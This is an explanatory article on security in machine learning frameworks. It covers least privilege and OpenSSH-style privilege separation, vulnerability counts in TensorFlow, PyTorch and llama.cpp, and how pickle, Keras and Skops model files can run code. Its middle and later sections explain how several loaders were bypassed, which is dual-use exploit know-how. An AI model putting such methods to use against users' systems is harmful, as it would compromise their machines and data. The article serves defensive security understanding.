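# Least privilege, module decoupling and security verification in machine learning frameworks

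## What is a machine learning framework, and what would least privilege mean for one?

A machine learning framework is software that builds, trains, loads or runs machine learning models. PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras are well-known frameworks for building and training them. Inference engines such as vLLM and llama.cpp mainly run models that are already trained. MLSysBook's textbook chapter *AI Frameworks* compares frameworks to operating systems because both hide the hardware behind a standard set of commands, so a researcher can ask for a matrix multiplication without knowing which chip will carry it out.

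The comparison fails on security. An operating system keeps programs apart and checks what each can access, but a framework ordinarily does neither for its own parts. It runs as one program, with all the permissions of the person who started it. Least privilege is the rule that each part of a program gets only the permissions its job needs. Applying it to a framework requires knowing what the parts are and what each one does.

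### The layers of a framework

Users first encounter the Python interface, a library of functions such as `torch.randn`, which makes an array of random numbers. Little of the arithmetic happens in Python. Each available computation is called an operator, and a dispatcher below the Python interface picks the code that suits the data. There is one implementation for the main processor, another for an Nvidia GPU, and often a further layer that records the calculation so that training can work backwards through it. According to ezyang's (2020) blog post on PyTorch's internals, the dispatcher keeps a table of function pointers for every operator, which give the places in memory where the candidate pieces of code begin. One line of Python can call several operators. In a trace printed in PyTorch's *Operator Registration* (2025), a request for a three-by-three random array calls one operator that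 calls two more, the first to reserve memory and the second to fill it. PyTorch has over 3,500 built-in operators, counting variants.

The operators are mostly C++ and GPU code, where the programmer has to keep every read and write inside the right area of memory. According to Debian's pages for each project's *Security Policy*, PyTorch 2.6 has about 1.28 million lines of Python and 900,000 of C++, and even llama.cpp has about 354,000 lines of C++.

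A framework also has parts outside this core. The model loader reads a stored model file, rebuilds the model's structure and restores its parameters. The distributed runtime lets copies of the framework on several machines share one job by exchanging messages. A serving layer accepts requests over a network and sends back predictions. Third-party packages supply the rest, including image decoders, numerical routines and the GPU maker's libraries.

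All these layers usually share one process, the unit to which the operating system grants memory and permissions. The dispatcher passes control to an operator through an ordinary function call, which the operating system neither detects nor checks. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports that a single call to load a model can produce thousands of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. These come from the framework's internals, the GPU start-up code and third-party packages, and the operating system cannot distinguish them by source. An attacker who exploits a flaw in any layer can therefore use every permission the process has. PyTorch starts extra processes for some work, such as loading training data, but it does so for speed, and by default those processes run under the same account with the same permissions.

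The dispatcher is a good example of module decoupling, in which parts depend on each other only through narrow, defined interfaces, but it doesn't protect those parts from each other. PyTorch's *Registering a Dispatched Operator in C++* (2020) explains that outside developers can add implementations from a separate library, even for core operators, without editing the original definition. The added library loads into the same process and can read or change everything in it. Isolating it would require a barrier that the operating system or the hardware enforces, and the dispatcher has none.

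### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder gave both principles their classic statement in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They held that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because the investigator has to examine only the programs that hold the misused privilege.

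Complete mediation is the companion rule: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. They also asked for fail-safe defaults, so that a system refuses any access that isn't expressly permitted, as an allowlist does. They offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

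*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, restates the two rules in current terms. A reference monitor sits between an untrusted component and the resources it requests. The monitor permits or rejects each request according to a policy, and no request may bypass it.

A framework that runs in one process has no such monitor between its parts. The operating system checks system calls, but it distinguishes only between processes, so the code that decodes photographs has the same permissions as the code that downloads models.

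### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

Network servers had the same problem a generation ago. OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, had a server process that needed superuser rights (control of the whole machine) throughout each session. It used them to read the password database, sign with the server's private key and open terminals. The same process also interpreted messages from strangers, so a bug in that code could give a stranger control of the machine.

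Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server into two processes. The monitor keeps the superuser rights, and an unprivileged child process handles all the network traffic. Before anyone has logged in, the child runs under an otherwise unused account, with an empty directory as its entire file system. It must send the monitor a request for any privileged operation.

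The monitor checks each request against a short list of permitted requests, which changes as the login proceeds. At first the child may request only encryption parameters and one signature. Once the two sides have agreed on keys, it may only check whether a user name is valid, and after that it may submit passwords or other proofs of identity. The monitor shuts down if it receives an invalid request. The design of the requests also limits the child's access, since it can obtain a signature but no request returns the private key.

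The change modified about 950 of 44,000 existing lines (2%) and added about 3,000 new ones. Afterwards, about two thirds of the code, including libraries, ran without special privileges. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds, up from 0.775. Provos and colleagues also reviewed five known flaws and concluded that the separation would have contained all of them. They based this on which process runs each faulty function and did not mount the attacks. One flaw was in zlib, an external compression library, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. The team also estimated that two thirds of future bugs would yield no extra privileges, assuming that bugs are spread evenly over the code. OpenSSH's developers have since made the separation mandatory.

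Provos and colleagues had to improve the interfaces between several subsystems before they could separate them, and they thought this made the code clearer. OpenSSH was also a favourable case because few of its operations needed privileges and little data had to cross between the two processes. Provos and colleagues attribute the negligible slowdown to this. A framework, however, constantly moves images and large arrays between its layers, and FreePart, a research system that splits frameworks into isolated processes, had to deal with this traffic.

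### An image classifier, step by step

A small photo-labeling service, for example, might download a pretrained image classifier from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where users share models. It then loads the model, reads users' photos from one folder, runs the model on a GPU and writes the labels to another folder. The table compares what each step needs with what else it can do when the whole service runs as one process under an ordinary account. The last column gives only examples for each step, because by default every step can do everything listed in that column.

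| Step | Files it needs | Network it needs | Devices it needs | What it can also do by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download the model | Write one model file | The hub's address | None | Read users' photos, rewrite old results |
| Load the model | Read the model file and the framework's libraries | None | GPU, to receive the parameters | Connect to any address, start other programs |
| Read a photo | Read that photo | None | None | Read everyone else's photos, replace the model file |
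| Run the model | None | None | GPU | Read any file the account can open and send it elsewhere |
| Write the label | Write to the results folder | None | None | Delete photos, copy the account's saved passwords and keys |

According to an earlier version of TensorFlow's security policy, TensorFlow may by default read and write files, use the network and start other processes while it runs a model, all with the permissions of its own process.

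The table simplifies what a framework needs. GPU drivers open device files, and libraries inspect the machine as they start. Ali and Case point out that a program may read Linux's description of the processor either to detect the hardware or to spy on the host. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, they argue that loading, inference and training each involve a narrow and highly predictable set of interactions with the host. These views are compatible, because a step can have a predictable purpose, such as reading one model file, and still produce many system calls that are hard to interpret individually.

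Restricting the process as a whole would give limited protection, because a process that performs all five steps needs access to everything those steps use: the hub, the photos, the GPU and the results folder. Even if the owner removed all other permissions, an attacker who exploited a flaw in the photo-reading code could still read every user's pictures and send them out through the hub. The service could partly reduce this risk by giving up network access after downloading and loading are finished, before it reads the first photo. However, it alternates between reading photos and running the model for as long as it runs, so keeping the photo-reading code away from the GPU requires a second process.

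Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* already require engineers to parse images, audio and video in a sandboxed process, which has few permissions of its own. Engineers can either sandbox the whole model or convert the file to a simple, safe format before it reaches the process that hosts the model. They must also assume that anyone who controls an input to a model controls the model's output.

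### Four ways in

An attacker can reach the photo service through a model file, an input, a network message or a software dependency.

The model file is the most direct route for an attacker, because several formats can carry code. A file in pickle, Python's built-in format for stored objects, can run commands as it loads. TensorFlow's developers tell users to assume that an untrusted TensorFlow saved model can execute arbitrary code when loaded. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in the spring of 2026 and caught 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face, or about four in every 10,000 they scanned from that site. That is a minimum, since their method reports a model only if it does something harmful while they watch. One of the 41 opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker sends commands to the victim's machine. It had gone unnoticed for three days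 and been downloaded 108 times. Such code runs with the privileges of the process that loads the model, so the reverse shell could not have connected to the attacker if that process had no network access.

A photo that contains no code can still be used in an attack if it is shaped to trigger a memory-safety bug in the decoder, a flaw that lets a program read or write outside its proper area of memory. TensorFlow's developers consider PNG, BMP and GIF images, along with a few audio and data formats, safe to accept from strangers, based on the security history of the decoding libraries. They tell users to sandbox everything else, including JPEG, the usual format for photographs. PyTorch's developers advise anyone who accepts untrusted inputs to give the model "only the permissions strictly required", but leave users to work out which those are.

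Network messages arrive through the distributed runtime or the serving layer. For performance, PyTorch's distributed functions accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checking it. PyTorch's developers warn that anyone with network access can execute code with the privileges of the user running PyTorch. The photo service fits on one machine, so it can leave these functions off, but its owner might still want to put a server in front of it. PyTorch has its own serving program, TorchServe. According to its *Security Policy*, TorchServe listens by default on five ports that only the same machine can reach, but its developers plan no more security patches.

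A software dependency can be dangerous in two ways. It may contain an accidental flaw, as zlib did, or an attacker may have written it or taken it over, in which case its code can run as soon as the service imports it. In a framework that runs as a single process, the consequences are much the same, because the package has all the framework's permissions.

Some attacks target a model's predictions rather than the host system. An attacker may alter a photo so that the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, or add misleading examples to the training data. Digregorio and colleagues distinguish the attacker they study, who wants control of the host system, from one who uses poisoning to change what the model predicts. Least privilege does not prevent a wrong label, because the service has permission to write labels. Practical advice often covers both kinds of attack together. PyTorch's policy,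 for instance, puts malicious inputs and prompt injection (the use of crafted text to steer a model's output) under one heading.

### CVE entries and severity scores

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalogue of known software flaws. Each entry gives a flaw a number, a description and the versions it affects. For example, *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), as published in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. A model file could run an attacker's commands even when the user had chosen `weights_only`, a setting meant to restrict what a file can do as it loads. The entry lists 2.6.0 as the fixed version and classifies the flaw under a standard type of weakness, deserialization of untrusted data, which means rebuilding objects in memory from a file or message that an attacker may have written.

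Many entries come with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) rates a later flaw in the same PyTorch setting 8.8, or "High". The scorer answered that an attacker can strike over a network, without difficulty and without an account; that the victim has to act, in this case by loading the file; and that a successful attack does serious harm to the secrecy, integrity and availability of the system.

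Maintainers may judge a flaw less serious than its score suggests. In *CVE-2026-24747*, Debian's entry for the 8.8 flaw, the Linux distribution's maintainers call it a "Minor issue", and two Debian releases still carry vulnerable versions. Scores also depend on the version of the scoring system. OSV's *PyTorch susceptible to local Denial of Service* (2025) lists a PyTorch flaw that lets a local user crash the program at 3.3 under version 3 and 1.9 under version 4. All of these are base scores, which describe a flaw apart from any particular installation. The 8.8 applies equally to a loader that runs with full access to a researcher's account and to one confined to a process with a single readable file and no network, where an attacker would gain far less.

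## Where do the vulnerabilities in these frameworks lie?

Researchers who study vulnerability records mostly find ordinary programming mistakes, many of them in the C++ layers. Typically the code uses an array index without checking it against the array's length, or multiplies two numbers whose product is too large for the variable that holds it. The largest counts use data that end in 2021 and January 2023, and TensorFlow dominates them. Later records add Keras and llama.cpp. The most severe llama.cpp flaws presented at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference held in August 2026, are of a kind that rarely appears in the older samples.

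### Two large counts

Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues examined the development histories of TensorFlow, PyTorch and five libraries for data handling and numerical work in *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (2023). They searched every commit (a recorded change to the code) up to September 1, 2021 for security-related words and found 5,609 candidates. After reading the messages, code changes and linked discussions, they judged that 683 of these fixed a vulnerability. The whole sample contained only 36 CVEs, all for TensorFlow.

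Faulty memory handling, such as leaks and null pointers, accounted for 33% of the 683 flaws, and numeric errors for 28.9%. Another 14% were buffer errors, in which a program reads or writes past the end of an area of memory. The team also sorted the flaws by symptom. In 30% the program used up memory or another resource, in 26% the operating system stopped it for accessing forbidden memory, in 22% it behaved unexpectedly, and in 20% it crashed in some other way. Developers notice these effects, but an attacker may be able to do far more with the same flaw. The most common fix, at 22.6%, was to add a check, usually on the shape or another property of a tensor, the multidimensional array in which frameworks store numbers.

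Shiri Harzevili and colleagues call missing checks on tensors and arrays the most frequent root cause. Their tables list more cases of improper memory management (112) than of missing checks (73), but half of those 112 come from NumPy, a numerical library written partly in C. In TensorFlow and PyTorch together, missing checks outnumber improper memory management 56 to 4. The table gives some of their counts for the three projects. The same vulnerability can appear in more than one row, because a missing check is a cause and the other three rows are types of flaw.

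| | TensorFlow | PyTorch | NumPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vulnerabilities counted | 250 | 75 | 149 |
| Missing check on a tensor or array | 42 | 14 | 14 |
| Integer overflow | 63 | 18 | 13 |
| Null pointer | 25 | 7 | 10 |
| Memory leak | 6 | 2 | 64 |

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, used a similar method on TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras, the older framework Caffe and the computer-vision library OpenCV, with data up to January 10, 2023. They combined 443 CVEs with a keyword search of accepted code changes, and two of them labeled the results independently. They found 3,049 vulnerabilities, of which 2,154 were in TensorFlow. The largest of their seven groups of root causes is poor control of resources such as memory and tensors, with 950 cases. Incorrect calculation accounts for 418. The other five groups cover parallel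 work, missing protection, unusual cases, unchecked input and output, and breaches of coding rules. About 90% of the repairs changed fewer than 100 lines.

Lai and colleagues also found that unchecked tensors and unchecked algorithm parameters make up 97% of the flaws specific to deep learning. The figure is partly a result of their classification scheme, since most of the categories they defined for such flaws are failures to validate something. There are also smaller samples, such as the 241 CVEs that FreePart classifies as part of its work on isolation.

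Neither of the two large studies required a working attack before counting a flaw, so their totals are counts of bugs that might matter to security. For example, Shiri Harzevili and colleagues include insufficient numerical precision, and Lai and colleagues include a division by zero in a Keras layer.

The studies also provide little evidence about least privilege. Lai and colleagues classify only about 0.2% of their cases as failures of protection mechanisms, although they call the lack of such mechanisms prevalent. Their method finds flaws through the changes that repair them, so it misses barriers that were never added, such as one between a framework's image decoder and the user's files.

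### From a Python call to a stray read

A TensorFlow flaw from 2021 shows how a missing check can cause a memory error. *CVE-2021-37639 (GCVE-0-2021-37639)*, an entry in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, a Luxembourg incident-response centre, concerns the operator that restores saved tensors from a file. The operator's arguments include a list of tensor names and a number, `preferred_shard`, that controls which position in the list it looks up.

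Suppose a caller supplies a list of two names, stored as text strings, and the integer 50. Both arguments have the right type, so there is no obvious reason for the Python layer to reject them, and TensorFlow passes them to the C++ code. The operator then tries to read the list's entry at position 50 without checking 50 against the list's length.

Python would raise an error at this point, but C++ ordinarily computes an address by adding 50 times the size of one entry to the start of the list. That address is well past the two names, in memory that may hold something else belonging to the same process. The operator reads those bytes as though they were a name. The program may crash, or it may keep running and expose data the caller should not see. If the caller sends an empty list instead, the operator follows a null pointer, an address that refers to nothing, and the program usually crashes.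 Checking the number against the list's length would have prevented both problems.

Some operators had checks that did not work. In CVE-2021-29608 (GCVE, 2021), the code checked whether one input tensor was empty but not the others. It also had checks against out-of-bounds reads, but these did nothing in release builds, the versions that users install. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues describe an operator that allows −1 as a special value for its `axis` argument. Its check also accepted every number below −1, which let a caller access memory before the start of the buffer.

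A check that catches bad input can still leave a vulnerability. In CIRCL's *CVE-2021-29523 (GCVE-0-2021-29523)* (2021), TensorFlow aborts the whole process when a check detects an invalid shape. No stray read occurs, but anyone who can supply the shape can stop the program.

### Sizes that wrap around

An integer variable has a fixed number of bits, so a result that needs more bits loses its highest ones. For example, a table of 65,536 by 65,537 numbers has 4,295,032,832 entries. A 32-bit variable with no negative values can hold at most 4,294,967,295 before it wraps around to zero, so it would store the number of entries as 65,536. A program that uses this figure to reserve memory makes room for 65,536 numbers and may then write more than four billion.

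llama.cpp has had this problem repeatedly in the code that reads GGUF, its format for model files. The header of a GGUF file states the shapes, types and number of the tensors that follow, and llama.cpp uses these figures to decide how much memory to reserve and how far to read. In Vulners' *CVE-2026-33298*, certain tensor dimensions make the function that calculates a tensor's size return a far smaller number, and the file then passes validation.

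Converting a number from one type to another can do similar damage. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* describes a check in llama.cpp's vocabulary loader that compares the room in a buffer with the length of a token, a fragment of text. The code first converted the length to a signed 32-bit integer, so a length of three billion became about minus 1.3 billion. A negative length passed the check for any buffer, and the program then copied the original three billion bytes.

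A memory bug matters more in a GGUF parser than in a TensorFlow operator. A TensorFlow saved model can already run code, so a bug in an operator gives a malicious author little extra. A GGUF file is supposed to hold only numbers and descriptions, so a bug in the parser may be what lets its author run code at all.

The parser has had repeated vulnerabilities. According to Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, Neil Archibald reported insufficient checking of input files to the developers in January 2024, and they released patches within a week. An overflow in the parser followed in 2025 (OSV, *CVE-2025-53630*). In March 2026, the tracker page *llama.cpp — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* added a flaw that bypasses the 2025 fix, and 12 days later it added the wrong tensor size described above. In May, oss-security's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in llama.cpp GGUF Format Parsers*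 (2026) reported several more, the worst of which was a missing upper limit on one value in the file. The developers have been correcting one calculation at a time, and similar errors keep turning up, which is a reason to confine the parser as well as repair it.

### The ten llama.cpp flaws at DEF CON 34

In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026), of the security company Cyera, describe the ten vulnerabilities they presented at a conference. llama.cpp is the engine inside Ollama, LM Studio and many other programs for running models locally, so a flaw in it can affect all of them.

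The ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp were concentrated in three places where its C++ code, which manages memory manually, depends on something external: the connection to Android apps, the handling of web requests, and the numbers in a GGUF header. Some are of familiar types, including an unchecked multiplication and a read past the end of an array. The two with the highest scores, 9.2 under CVSS version 4, are use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

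Both arise in llama.cpp's web server when the operator turns on an option that unloads the model after a period without requests. The sequence runs as follows:

1. A request arrives, and a worker thread (one of several strands of work inside the process) confirms that the model is loaded.
2. The worker gives up its lock and starts to read the request, which takes a while if the request is long.
3. The main thread decides that the server is idle and releases the model's memory, including the vocabulary that turns text into tokens.
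4. The worker finishes reading and looks up the vocabulary at its old address.

By then the address may hold something else, possibly text from another request. Tokarev and Itach got the server to read from an address they had chosen about once in every 100 attempts, but they did not take the further steps needed to run commands on the server. On Android, they ran code with the app's permissions by exploiting a similar race between one thread that uses the model and another that releases it. Dozens of projects had copied the faulty sample code, and replacing it in llama.cpp does not fix those copies.

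Checking shapes and indices would not have stopped these two races, because every value in the request can be valid. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues list only six use-after-free flaws among their 683. Part of the difference must come from the software, since their sample consists of libraries, whereas llama.cpp includes a server that handles many requests at once and loads and unloads a large model between requests. The unloading option dates only from December 2025.

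Five of the ten flaws, including both server flaws, were still unpatched when Tokarev and Itach checked on June 1, 2026. They have published their own patches for those five.

### Counts and the decisions behind them

Lai and colleagues counted 407 TensorFlow CVEs by January 2023. *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities*, a tracker page, listed 432 in June 2026. Even allowing for differences between databases, new CVEs had nearly stopped appearing. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that vulnerabilities across the supply chain of large language models peaked in 2021, and attributes the peak to core packages such as TensorFlow.

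Better code may explain some of the drop in advisories, but changes in reporting explain much of it. When advisories peaked, TensorFlow's own developers were looking for flaws, and the last advisories listed for 2022 are marked "discovered internally". TensorFlow's current policy treats memory corruption in an operator as a security issue only if an attacker can exploit it through a harmless, production-grade model. On huntr, a site that rewards researchers for reporting flaws, a TensorFlow crash caused by an oversized argument was rated only "informative" in April 2024, whereas the deliberate abort of 2021 had received a CVE. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) still reports 13 new bugs in the operators of TensorFlow, PyTorch and PaddlePaddle, most of them memory errors that cause no visible crash.

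CVE counts are also unreliable for comparing projects. With the same keywords, Lai and colleagues found about five flaws in TensorFlow for every CVE it had, but 217 flaws in PyTorch and only one CVE. TensorFlow was the only one of the five projects that published its own security advisories. Keras had no CVEs in their data, so a ranking by CVE count in early 2023 would have made it look the safest of the five. But when Digregorio and colleagues searched Keras and PyTorch in 2026 for flaws that a malicious model could exploit, they found eight, seven of them in Keras, all triggered while a model loads.

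For llama.cpp, even the total number of CVEs is uncertain. One tracker listed 18 in April 2026, and *ggml-org llama.cpp Vulnerabilities* listed 13 in June. The ten flaws from Cyera nearly went without CVE numbers. Tokarev and Itach began reporting flaws in July 2025, but the project closed several of their reports without a fix, and MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, never assigned entries. VulnCheck, a company that can also issue CVE numbers, reserved numbers for all ten on May 7, 2026. The project had meanwhile adopted a change by the developer ngxson (2026) to "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". Its security policy from early 2026 excludes server bugs that can only cause denial of service. Outside bodies still issue entries. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026), for example, covers a flaw in the llama.cpp component that shares work between machines, even though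 the project's own report had closed automatically for lack of activity.

Which weaknesses are most common also depends on the software studied. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) covers 529 vulnerabilities from 77 projects, a set that extends far beyond frameworks. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) covers 295 GitHub security advisories for packages related to language models. Code injection is the most common weakness there, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. Memory errors do not lead, but many of these packages are Python programs built around a model, where such errors are rarer. The analysis found no type of coding flaw unique to language models.

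These counts also treat every entry equally, whatever it lets an attacker do. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes a bug in PyTorch's compiler that produced wrong numbers and received a CVE, just as a flaw that permits code execution would. None of TensorFlow's 432 entries appears in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, although 260 have public exploit code.

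The severity of a crash depends mostly on who else relies on the process. A researcher who passes a bad shape to an operator in a notebook loses the session and perhaps some unsaved work, but could already run any code on that machine. On a shared server, the same call can cut off every user. The vulnerability tracker stack.watch has a 2023 entry for a crash in a common TensorFlow layer that could take down a cloud service, but only if the attacker can supply input to that layer. In the photo-labeling service, strangers choose the pixels and dimensions of their pictures, but they could set `preferred_shard` only if the owner exposed it or loaded a model written by one of them.

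## Can a model file be loaded without giving it the user's privileges?

It can if the file holds only the model's parameters and the loader has no exploitable bugs. A file that also describes the model's structure is harder to restrict, because the loader has to turn that description into running code. In 2025 and 2026, researchers bypassed several loaders whose documentation presented them as safe. Safer formats and restricted loaders don't change the loading process's permissions, so an attacker who bypasses them gains the user's privileges.

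### Why reading a pickle can run code

A pickle is a small program. Python's pickle module contains an interpreter, the Pickle Machine, which follows the file's instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack. Many instructions only build plain data, such as a number or a list. Others import a Python function or class by name, or call one that has been imported.

Python needs those instructions because some objects can't be rebuilt from plain data alone. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, give the example of a tensor class that keeps its numbers in a separate file. The programmer adds a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. Saving and loading then work as follows:

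1. When the user saves the tensor, Python calls `__reduce__` and writes the name of the returned function into the pickle, along with its argument, the name of the file with the numbers.
2. When someone loads the pickle, one instruction imports the function by its name and puts it on the stack.
3. Further instructions add the argument.
4. Another instruction calls the function and leaves the finished tensor on top of the stack, where Python collects it.

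An attacker who writes a pickle by hand can put a different name in it, such as the name of the standard function for running operating-system commands. The Pickle Machine imports and calls that function in the same way, with the user's permissions, before the user has a model to inspect.

Security researchers have publicized this danger since 2011, but pickle remains common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle models in 44.9% of them. Users downloaded pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month. PyTorch's standard save and load functions still use pickle by default, according to its manual page *Serialization semantics* (May 2026).

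### What each format lets a file express

The safer alternatives all restrict what a file can express. Several store their descriptions in JSON, a plain-text format for nested names and values.

| Format or loader | What the file can contain | What the loader refuses | What the user has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pickle | Nearly any Python object, and calls to any function | Nothing | Sometimes the model's class |
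| PyTorch's `weights_only` | Tensors, simple values, lists and dictionaries | Any class or function outside an allowlist | The code that defines the model |
| safetensors | Parameters and one JSON object of metadata | Everything else, since the format has no place for it | The code that defines the model |
| ONNX | Parameters and a graph of predefined operators | Other operators, unless an added library defines them | Nothing, if the model converts |
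| Keras with `safe_mode` | A JSON description of the whole model, plus parameters | Layers that contain stored Python code | Definitions of any custom layers |
| Skops | A JSON description of a scikit-learn model's objects and functions | Types that neither Skops nor the user trusts | Approval of unfamiliar types |

Files for `weights_only` and safetensors omit the code that defines the model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) points out that this only moves the risk from the file to the code if the user then copies the code from an unverified source. Omitting the code helps a great deal when the user can get it from a library they already trust. The photo-labeling service, for instance, could load its classifier from safetensors if an installed library defines that type of classifier.

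ONNX, a format for exchanging models between frameworks, keeps the model's structure but builds it only from a fixed set of operators. The documentation of scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for storing models. However, many scikit-learn models don't convert, and those that do are much better suited to making predictions than to further training. Kellas and colleagues say some ONNX operations could be abused in specific settings, though they know of no real attacks.

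Keras and Skops are designed to save a complete, trainable model without using pickle. Digregorio and colleagues found serious flaws in both.

### PyTorch's restricted loader and its bypasses

PyTorch's `weights_only` setting keeps the pickle format but restricts its interpreter. The original code change, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, permitted numbers, text, simple containers, tensors and a few related types, but left the setting off by default. According to PyTorch's manual, the setting has been on by default since version 2.6 unless the caller supplies their own pickle module. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* describes pickle as inherently unsafe and cites an attack by an intern at ByteDance. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the same default in January 2026.

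Version 2.6 also fixed CVE-2025-32434, the first of the two bypasses mentioned above. Version 2.10.0 fixed the second, CVE-2026-24747, which has a severity score of 8.8. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the loader let a file apply an instruction meant for dictionaries to other kinds of object. It also failed to check the number of elements a file declared against the data present. Either mistake could corrupt memory and might lead to arbitrary code execution. An allowlist of names doesn't protect against this, because the attack targets the interpreter that reads the names. The GGUF parser in llama.cpp has the same weakness.

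*Machine Learning Bug Bonanza*, by the software security company JFrog, describes a way to bypass `weights_only`, which was still off by default at the time. PyTorch's loading function also accepted TorchScript, a format for whole programs. Even with `weights_only` on, a TorchScript model could overwrite any file the user could write to when the model ran. The attacker could write only pickle files, but if another program on the machine regularly loaded a pickle, the attacker could replace that pickle with their own.

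The restriction also blocks harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used a function or class outside the default allowlist. Users can extend the list, but they must work out for themselves which additions are safe. The developers of flair, a language-analysis library, turn the restriction off in their loading function so that flair's models will load. A user who calls that function gets unrestricted pickle loading without choosing it.

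### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Digregorio and colleagues read the loading code of Keras and Skops by hand and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a model file run arbitrary code. Before this work, no CVE concerned Keras's `safe_mode` or its current file format, and Skops had only one. The six flaws received seven CVE numbers, with severity scores from 7.3 to 8.7.

| Cause | Software | CVE | Repair |
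|---|---|---|---|
| A name leads to a dangerous function | Keras | CVE-2025-1550 | Version 3.9 imports only from a short list of modules, mostly its own |
| A file reuses trusted code | Keras | CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-9906 | Keras checks the type of each imported object and blocks several internal functions |
| A check covers one field, but the loader uses another | Skops (two flaws) | CVE-2025-54413, CVE-2025-54412 | Version 0.12.0 makes the checked fields match what the loader uses |
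| The loader silently falls back to an old format | Keras | CVE-2025-9905 | Version 3.11.3 applies `safe_mode` to the old format |
| The loader silently falls back to an old format | Skops | CVE-2025-54886 | Version 0.13.0 requires explicit permission to use pickle |

A Keras model file contains a JSON document that identifies each layer by the name of a Python module and a class within it. Keras imported whatever the document named and made no further checks if that was an ordinary function. A file could therefore list Python's function for starting other programs as a layer. Keras called the function while assembling the model, with arguments taken from the connections between layers, which the file also describes.

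Keras 3.9 blocked this route by limiting imports to trusted modules. Digregorio and colleagues bypassed the limit with Keras's own code. A Lambda layer, which wraps a custom function, can refer to that function by name without storing its code. Their test file used an internal Keras function to turn off safe mode, then used Keras's loading function to open a second model without protection. Every function came from a module on the allowlist. The allowlist was too coarse because it let an attacker call any function in a trusted module with arguments of their choosing.

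Skops shows the user a list of unfamiliar types and loads the file only after the user approves them. For one kind of entry in the file, it checked a module name and a function name together but used only the function name to make the call. The user could see what looked like part of an ordinary scikit-learn model while Skops called a general-purpose function that could call anything else. For another kind of entry, Skops checked two fields but used a third to choose which attribute of an object to fetch. A chain of such entries led from a harmless object to Python's built-in functions, including those that run text as code. Even a careful reviewer could not have caught either trick, because the list did not match what Skops would do.

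The last two flaws involve older formats. Keras still opens models in HDF5, its previous format, where a Lambda layer can contain arbitrary code. If the user requested safe mode for such a file, Keras silently ignored the request. Google's security team declined to fix this, but Keras's developers did. Skops had a similar problem in the function that writes a model's documentation page. If the file wasn't a ZIP archive, Skops passed it to joblib, a library that relies on pickle. Skops checked the file's contents rather than its extension, so it also passed joblib any pickle file named as a Skops file.

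### How JSON can act as code

JSON has no instructions for importing or calling anything. In Keras and Skops, the loader does the importing and calling, and the file specifies the functions and their arguments. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that such a file is as risky as one that contains code directly.

The risk depends on what code a model file can call. A file that specifies a standard layer with 64 units selects from options that the framework's developers defined. If the file can name any module and function, it can call anything installed on the machine. ONNX has fixed operators, so it exposes much less than the Keras format did, although neither uses pickle for the model's structure.

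Models with safetensors parameters can have the same problem, because libraries often read a configuration as well. Unit 42 found it in Nvidia's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS and Apple's FlexTok. All three passed a model's configuration to Hydra, a tool that creates the object a configuration names. The developers expected configurations to name the libraries' own classes, but Hydra accepts the name of any function. In Uni2TS, the configuration was in a separate JSON file next to the parameters. FlexTok could also read it from the metadata inside the safetensors file.

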